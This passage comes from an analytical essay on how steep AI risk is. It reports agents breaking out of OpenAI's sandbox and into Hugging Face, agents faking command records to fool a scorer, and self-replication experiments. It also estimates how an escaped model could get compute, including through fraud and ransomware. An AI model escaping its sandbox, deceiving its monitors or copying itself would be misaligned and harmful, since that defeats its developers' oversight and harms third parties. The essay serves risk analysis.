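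Those two figures don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to break rules, since one run can contain several unsanctioned actions and the comparison depends on how many runs each model had. The 8% mainly measures propensity, because an agent can exceed its permissions without defeating any barrier.

### A threshold or poor security

The Hugging Face incident could mean that AI models have crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The best evidence for this view is that the agents found new security holes in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems before people noticed.

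The break-in could also mean that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. The company gave tens of thousands of persistent agents access to a shared server, assigned some of them impossible tasks, left out monitoring it already used elsewhere and did not act on several warnings. On 19 July, agents also took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known Linux vulnerability. A sandbox with no route to the internet, even through another server, would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face.

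Poor test security explains the escape from OpenAI better than it explains the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face was running an ordinary business, and the agents got in by combining exposed credentials with unknown vulnerabilities, weaknesses that many companies probably have. OpenAI can cut a test off from the internet, but an agent doing useful work often needs internet access. Safety then also depends on the security of every system the agent can reach, which is much more expensive to improve than a sandbox.

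The incident doesn't show where a threshold lies, if there is one. Two models of similar size took part, and OpenAI's report gives no breakout rates for older models. Even if danger rises steadily with capability, a public incident could still have happened suddenly once someone gave enough agents the opportunity.

### What OpenAI changed and what happened next

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and removed the package server from its research sandboxes. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It now puts high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer let them out. It is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely when they can't finish a task.

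The company also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Automated monitors now check all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI improved them after studying this one.

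To make these changes, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. It reports significant costs and delays to its research.

They also didn't prevent another breakout. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

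The September breakout did far less damage than the one in July, as we would expect if better security limits the harm without stopping every escape. But one case can't confirm this, and the agent may have had no reason to go further.

### Why the breakouts were far from a takeover

The agents escaped from their sandboxes, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers. Most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped on 12 July. To continue without OpenAI, agents would have needed to copy the model itself to other computers and keep it running there.

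The agents also weren't trying to keep power. Their reasoning was mostly about passing the test, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Hugging Face could shut them out by revoking credentials, and they had no human allies or control over anything physical that would have helped them resist.

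Some of these limits come from how the agents tend to behave and could disappear without any gain in capability. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the automated scorer. Agents trying to hide their actions from people could use the same method more carefully, which would make them harder to monitor.

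The agents came closest to lasting control inside OpenAI. By 19 July, they had administrator access to a cluster of research computers and had reached some of the credentials for the company's cloud systems. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the company later rebuilt the cluster. To stay in control, the agents would have had to keep their access despite that response, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they had prepared for it.

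## AI systems that speed up AI training code

The second reason *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives for a steep risk curve is that the best machine-learning engineers are far better than average ones. If so, an AI system that improves from average to excellent at engineering could suddenly get much more done, including work on AI itself.

### How much programmers differ

The idea that some programmers are many times as productive as others goes back to an experiment that Harold Sackman and colleagues published in 1968. They gave 12 experienced programmers the same problems, and the slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. But the programmers didn't all use the same language or way of working with the computer, which explains part of the gap.

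Later studies found smaller differences. In *Peopleware* (1987), Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister reported on programming contests in which the best performers did about ten times as well as the worst, but only about 2.5 times as well as the median. Programmers from the same company tended to do about equally well, so working conditions may matter as much as talent. Lutz Prechelt pooled many experiments in 1999 and found that the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half. In 2019, William Nichols compared several programs by each of several hundred people and found that about half the variation in effort was between programs by the same person.

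The ratio of best to worst also grows with the number of people tested. If programmers' times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the slower half typically takes twice as long as the faster half, the slowest in a group of 12 would take about 5 times as long as the fastest. In a group of 1,000 from the same population, the slowest would take about 28 times as long as the fastest, but the fastest would be only about 5 times as fast as the median.

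These studies mostly timed people on short tasks with a known solution. An engineer who realises that a month-long training run is pointless saves far more time than one who writes code quickly, and none of the studies measured that. The studies support the claim that excellent programmers are a few times faster than average ones on small jobs, but we can't use them to estimate how much more capable an AI would have to become to move from average to excellent.

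### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic measures this more directly. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The faster version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made AI training code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

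This looks like the steep curve that the argument about engineers predicts, but the human comparison is based on only a few hours' work. A person with a month would presumably achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. Two results are also too few to show whether the models improved steadily over the eleven months or mostly in one jump.

The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. If Anthropic had started from a version that was already 4 times as fast, Mythos Preview's final program would have been a 13-fold speed-up. Companies have already tuned the code they use to train their largest models, so there is less waste to remove. A program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, and considers the comparison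 between models more informative.

### Why faster code is not equally faster research

Even a real 52-fold speed-up of training code would not make research 52 times as fast, because researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and wait for other work. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share p of a project's time is spent on a step that becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times as fast.

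| Share of research time spent on the step | Overall speed-up if the step is 3 times as fast | Overall speed-up if the step is 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.43 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 |

A 17-fold improvement on the test makes research only about 14% faster in the first row, but more than triples its speed in the last row. A large improvement in one skill therefore speeds up research much more once AI can do nearly all the other steps too.

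Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Human review of that code then became a bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code, not their quality.

Engineers' own estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. In METR's 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They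 believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Today's models are far better, so they probably no longer slow developers down, but developers probably still have difficulty judging their own speed.

Deciding what to work on has been the hardest step for AI to take over. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and had its models suggest what to do next. A Claude model that was shown how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

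In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole studies. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that newer models do worse than older ones on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests judgement about AI safety research, once the testers remove a shortcut. That could mean that judgement isn't improving, or that researchers disagree about the right answers.

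Agents do better when someone else has chosen the problem and the way to score it. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open question of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

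### Two routes from engineering skill to danger

An AI system that is good at AI engineering could become more dangerous by improving itself or by helping build a more capable successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though some use the term only when no human takes part. AI companies want this work done and supply the computers, so the system doesn't need to escape or break any rule to do it.

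The other route is to do more with limited resources. A lack of computers is one of the circumstances that might hold back an escaped system. If the system could rewrite the software that runs it to need a quarter of the computation, the same machines could run four times as many copies. The gain would be small if the developers had already removed most of the wasted computation. The system would also need access to its own model files.

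Self-improvement could make AI systems more capable sooner, leaving people less time to prepare for the risks at each new level of capability. Using a system for AI research also changes what it can access. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI agents inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over such an agent could subtly influence future systems, and an agent with bad aims could presumably do the same.

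### When progress feeds on itself

A simple model shows when self-improvement leads to acceleration. Suppose each gain in capability makes research *a* times as fast, but the next gain takes *b* times as much work, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. The next gain then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, but if *a* is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more.

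The table follows two invented cases in which the first gain takes a year and the number of people and computers stays the same.

| Gain | Months needed if a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 | Months needed if a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10 | 14.4 |
| Third | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| Fifth | 5.8 | 24.9 |

In the middle column, the five gains take about three and a half years in total, and each takes less time than the one before. In the last column, they take almost seven and a half years. By the fifth gain in that column, AI has made research about 2.4 times as fast, but that gain still takes twice as long as the first.

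Taken literally, the middle column leads to an unlimited number of gains within six years, which can't happen, so at some point a has to fall or b has to rise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies a more detailed model in which research gets harder as it nears the limits of a given approach. In that model, a period of acceleration can end by itself, unless someone discovers a new approach that moves the limits.

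The threshold in Burtsev's model depends on how much AI helps research, how much of that help reaches the next system, and how quickly research gets harder, so it doesn't lie at any particular level of capability. Review delays or failed tests can keep a very capable system below the threshold. A company can cross it without noticing because the acceleration starts slowly. Progress can also be fast below the threshold if the company keeps adding staff and computers.

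Several companies can together cross the threshold for self-sustaining improvement even when none of them could alone. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much there and 0.4 times as much at a rival that learns from it, and the same is true in the other direction. Neither company could sustain its improvement alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement across the two.

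### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate which side of the threshold AI is on. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although they seem to be getting stronger. These figures correspond roughly to a = 1.09 and b = 1.15 in the simple model, so with the same people and computers, each point would take about 5% longer than the last.

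AI could be on either side of the threshold, depending on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, but they also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth. If that estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the required effect falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But the 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too high.

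Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI progress might speed up only on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as making code faster. Finding security holes is also fairly easy to check, so in that case the danger from cyberattacks could rise quickly while AI remained poor at other work a takeover would also require, such as winning allies.

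### Measures of how fast research is moving

Anthropic's index of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026). At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six working days' worth of labour every day, up from about half a day early in the year, according to Inc. Russia. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, those agents would cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

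These figures measure how much work AI does. To find out whether models were improving faster as a result, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. But METR concluded in a report published on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times.

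METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, but METR also counted models that Anthropic hadn't released, so looking only at public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

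METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. If the number is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Staff who used the newest internal model thought it made them 12 times as productive. Both estimates could be roughly true, because a team that does half its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed gets only 1.85 times as much done. METR treats the staff estimates as very weak evidence.

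There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

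Some sceptics think money explains more of the acceleration than AI does. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't causing the acceleration. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because companies also use a lot of computing power to run experiments and their AI assistants. Those assistants may be speeding up research, but only while companies can keep paying for more of them.

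A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. If AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped getting better at it, progress would gradually slow as the work got harder. To show that progress sustains itself, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising without faster growth in staff and computers. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

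Forecasts differ accordingly. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also expects much faster gains within a year or two (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). AISI is less definite in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. It thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up, and notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In a letter to the British prime minister published the same day, AISI's leaders say that shortages of computing power and data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

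Even a loop that stays below the threshold can increase the danger. AISI warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what new models can do and to test the protections against them. If research moves twice as fast, models advance as much during a three-month safety test as they used to in six months. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next models.

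## More compute: what twice the money buys, and what an escaped model could get

The third reason *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives for a steep risk curve is that doubling spending on computing power (compute) might turn a below-human AI into a far-above-human one. A single budget decision could then take a developer's AI past the entire human range before anyone could study systems near human level.

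### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates training resources to how well a model performs. For language models, performance usually means how well they predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure this by the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

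The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible part of the loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with twice the compute can make both the model and its training data about 1.4 times as large, which lowers the reducible part by about 10%.

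Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Twice the compute would lower the loss to 1.91, raising the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 14.4% to 14.8%. Halving the reducible part would take about 90 times the compute. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the original fit, but in their corrected version each doubling of compute still cuts the reducible part by only about 12%.

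Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into skill. A model whose predictions improve slightly may have memorised more football results, or it may have learned to do long division. A small drop in loss looks nothing like a leap from below human level to far above it, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Two newer ways to spend compute

In 2022, a developer with more compute mostly used it to train a bigger model on more text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. At run time, they let models write out longer reasoning before answering.

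OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model to combine the two. OpenAI reported that o1's score on a mathematics contest rose steadily each time it multiplied either kind of compute. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Six doublings of run-time compute therefore removed about a third of the errors, again a gradual improvement.

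Reinforcement learning gave developers one chance to get far more than usual out of a doubled budget. Suppose it uses 5% of the compute in a training run. If the developer doubles the total and spends all the extra on reinforcement learning, the compute for that stage grows 21-fold. The developer can't repeat this, because reinforcement learning then takes up more than half the budget. In July 2025, according to xAI, its Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the earlier prediction stage.

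Extra run-time compute can make an existing model more dangerous without any new training. On the cyber ranges, a larger token budget could move the same model through much of the steep part of the curve. But the user has to pay for the extra compute again with every task.

### How much one doubling buys

To roughly estimate what twice the money buys today, we need to know how fast training compute grows, how fast algorithms improve, and how fast the best models' scores rise. Effective compute combines the first two.

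- Compute in the largest training runs: 5 times as much each year
- Efficiency of algorithms: 3 to 6 times as high each year
- Effective compute: 15 to 30 times as much each year, or 3.9 to 4.9 doublings
- Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index: about 15 points higher each year
- Gain per doubling of effective compute: about 3 to 4 points

A developer that doubles its spending at most doubles its effective compute, so it gains about 3 or 4 points. The best models gain that much every two and a half to three months anyway.

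GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about a year later. On this estimate, the 17-point gain corresponds to four to six doublings. A developer still using the algorithms of August 2025 would have had to multiply its budget by between 20 and 50 to make the same gain.

The estimate assumes that better algorithms are interchangeable with more compute, although some help only large models. It assumes that each doubling adds the same number of points, and it attributes every gain to effective compute, including gains from better data and longer thinking. It also applies the average growth in the size of training runs to individual models. OpenAI has not published the compute behind GPT-5 or Astra, and there are no published estimates for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, so a higher score doesn't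 always come from a bigger training run.

If algorithms improve tenfold each year, the high estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, doubling compute adds only 2.7 points. It would have to add much more to support the claim in *How dangerous is human-level AI?*.

AISI estimated in February that the time horizon on its shorter cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If that increase is spread over the same growth in effective compute, each doubling of compute makes the horizon about one and a half times as long. Under the half-life model, a system with a 10% chance of completing a long attack would then have about a 22% chance. That is a serious increase in danger from one budget decision, though it is only one of many possible increases along the same curve.

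### How many doublings the human range covers

How far a developer gets with one doubling also depends on how much better a far-above-human system has to be than a below-human one.

The best argument for a short distance comes from biology. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is less than two doublings, yet people have built cities and flown to the Moon. If a similar increase in scale did as much for AI, the claim about doubling the budget would be roughly right. However, people also evolved language and a long childhood in which to learn what earlier generations discovered. Among people, brain size explains less than a tenth of the variation in intelligence test scores.

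The history of AI in games suggests a much longer distance. In records collected by AI Impacts, programs took about half a century to get from the level of a human beginner to the level of the best human players in chess, more than 30 years in Go and about 20 years in the video game StarCraft. Image classification took only about three years, but that was the time from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one.

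Years are a poor unit for comparing these histories with the present, because compute grew more slowly in the past. For most of the history of computer chess, the computing power available at a given price doubled roughly every two years. Over half a century, hardware alone contributed about 25 doublings, and better programs added to that. If effective compute kept growing at its recent pace, 25 doublings would take five or six years.

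Recent benchmarks have lasted much less time. Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, after about five or six doublings. Scores on CyberGym rose at a similar pace.

But a benchmark usually covers only a small part of the human range. CORE-Bench tests work that a competent graduate student could do with enough patience, and a brilliant scientist could not score higher. AI took fifteen months to become reliable at that work. In chess, the equivalent range of skill might run from a player who often forgets the rules to one who never does.

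The table shows what different distances would mean for a developer.

| Distance from below-human to far-above-human | Budget needed with today's algorithms | Time at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 times as large | about 3 months |
| 5 doublings | 32 times | 12 to 15 months |
| 10 doublings | about 1,000 times | 2 to 2.6 years |
| 25 doublings | about 34 million times | 5 to 6.4 years |

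Comparing two existing models gives a minimum for this distance. GPT-4, which was below the level of skilled people at most long tasks, scored about 126. Astra scored 41 points higher, or roughly 11 to 13 doublings. Yet Astra still falls short of outperforming the best people by a wide margin in nearly all intellectual work. It hid its actions only about half the time in Irregular's tests, and people at OpenAI still choose what to research. If GPT-4 counts as below-human, the whole distance is more than ten doublings, and twice the money would cover less than a tenth of it.

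A single skill can improve much faster than the average. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, and Astra, released a few months later, solved it every time. At the average pace, models released a few months apart differ by one or two doublings. Doubling a developer's budget might make one dangerous skill reliable, though it probably won't turn a mediocre system into a superintelligence.

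AI may also cross the last part of the range quickly. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that a system that learns as well as a person could take in information far faster than eyes and ears allow, without losing any of it. By the time it matched people at learning, it might therefore already know more than they do. This makes the curve steeper near human level, although the advantage comes from being software and would not require twice the compute.

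### What an escaped model would need to run on

Compute also limits what an AI system could do after an escape. The models in the July break-in never left OpenAI's computers. To keep operating without its developer, a model would need other computers to run on.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion would take up 5 terabytes. An H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 63 of them. Renting that many at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip would cost about $1.4 million a year. Copying the files over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 11 hours, which would give the developer time to notice.

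This hardware barrier looks strong for the most capable models and weak for small ones, which are also the least capable. A model with 9 billion parameters, for example, fits on a good home computer.

### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means a model sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a new computer without human help. UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) splits this into obtaining computers and money, getting a model's files, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. Models did well at obtaining compute from cloud companies, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long.

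The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. That is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds on 7% of single tries will meet it. As on the cyber ranges, success at individual tasks doesn't prove that a model can do the whole job.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests used simplified versions of the steps in controlled settings, so the 60% is not the chance that a model could replicate on the open internet.

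Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether an agent could both break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the best Anthropic model had succeeded in 6% and the best OpenAI model in 0%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A copy could also make further copies.

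The rise from 6% to 81% is steep, but Opus 4.6 was copying the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, so it did not have to steal its own files from Anthropic first. The Qwen models could also copy themselves, though less reliably. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33% while running on a single data-centre chip. In this case the smaller model copied itself more reliably, so shrinking a model doesn't always remove the skills it needs to spread.

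The targets in the study were easy. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. One of the copied models took up about 119 gigabytes, and network monitoring might well detect an unexpected transfer of that size.

### Models on television boxes

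Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without any data-centre hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the results of several experiments.

In one of them, the researchers themselves split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, but together they could run it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 17 words a minute. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at The Last Ones would take about eight years. The attempt would take less time than that because models read tokens faster than they write them, but a long attack would still be too slow to be practical.

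Another experiment tested replication on a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of its five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. Tom's Hardware points out that the models that can complete the process are too large for cheap devices.

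Small models can already do some of the steps. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, without any retraining. The message board helped the agents at OpenAI in much the same way.

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so a model about 25 times smaller would have to catch up within roughly half a year. The forecast covers only the replication tasks, which are easier to match GLM-5.2 on than its full range of abilities.

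Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objects that the test was set up to succeed. In comments that Nolan quotes, he points out that Anthropic's software started the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password. He is right that the study doesn't demonstrate what its title suggests. But the missing password is not entirely artificial, because some cheap television boxes leave the factory with a similar weakness. Because of the instruction to spread, the test measured whether the agents could spread, not whether they would do so unprompted, but a criminal could give the same instruction.

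### How much a hijacked fleet is worth

Even a successful replicator of this kind would have little computing power. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate for a network the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet (a collection of hijacked devices under one controller). Its two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, at 15 devices per copy, with a combined power of at most about 40 H100s. Renting that much power would cost less than $1 million a year at the price assumed above, and holding one of the largest models would take 63 chips.

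Unlike the 300 million human-level copies in Karnofsky's calculation, these would be weak models working at a crawl.

Such a network would also take time to grow. A smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on new devices, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take about seven weeks at one doubling every three days, or four months at one a week. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that each new copy requires a transfer of several gigabytes, so spreading faster produces more unusual traffic, a trade-off that favours defenders.

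The network would be hard to shut down because it would have no central server and most owners would never suspect their television box. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI might soon be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic's own figures suggest the network would be closer to a persistent nuisance, at least while it runs on cheap devices, though it could still help criminals send spam or knock websites offline, as ordinary botnets do.

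Some agents could avoid the hardware problem. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few easily copied text files and free software that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. The company that runs the model can cut the agent off. But if the model is open-weight, many companies may offer it, and all of them would have to cut the agent off.

### Whether an escaped model could pay its way

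An escaped system could also rent computers. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that most fears about replicating AI ignore hardware and economics. A model needs processors, memory and storage, and it must keep paying for them. He thinks honest online work might cover the running costs, but probably not the cost of training new models. He called the likelihood of autonomous replication in the short to medium term "extremely low".

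Rohlf accepts that crime could change the economics. The average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million, enough to run one of the largest models for more than three years at the prices above. He also doubts that the threat of arrest would deter an AI agent. His conclusion depended heavily on his view that no model at the time could find and exploit security holes well enough to take over other systems. Less than two years later, AI agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face.

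His point about the history of worms has held up better. Programs that copied themselves across a large part of the internet were common until the 2010s, then became rarer as software grew more varied and defenders patched it faster. A worm that relies on one security hole can't spread to machines that don't have it. But an AI agent may be able to adapt to each new machine, as the 9-billion-parameter model did with most types of hardware, in which case varied software would offer less protection.

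*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examined the same barriers and concluded that none seemed decisive. METR's researchers had expected rogue agents to struggle to earn money, but changed their minds after looking at existing crime. They estimated that 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They had also expected the agents to have trouble getting AI chips without a legal identity, but found many ways around that. They thought rogue agents might grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

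$200 million would rent about 9,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each. That is more than 200 times the computing power of the two million hijacked boxes, so stealing money looks like a far better way to get compute than hijacking devices. The leading AI companies would still have far more, with hundreds of thousands of chips. An escaped system with 9,000 H100s could do a lot of harm, but it would probably fall behind its former developer in AI research, where the feedback loop favours whoever has the most compute.

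METR and Rohlf disagree mostly about how well people would respond. Nobody can stop all online fraud, but there are far fewer sellers of AI chips than possible fraud victims, and governments could require those sellers to check who their customers are. A rogue system that bought more compute would also be easier to notice. But Karnofsky notes that human allies could rent the computers for it. The strength of this barrier depends on whether companies and governments reinforce it before they need it.

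The fastest way past the hardware barrier would be to break into a data centre. By Anthropic's figures, a single server with eight H100s has at least as much computing power as 400,000 television boxes. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show that a model could replicate through commercial data centres. The agents at OpenAI reached a cluster of research computers in July, but staff soon shut them out.

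## Contests against a far stronger player

No general AI system far above human level exists yet, so nobody can test one. But chess programs have been far better than people for about two decades, and ratings measure the gap.

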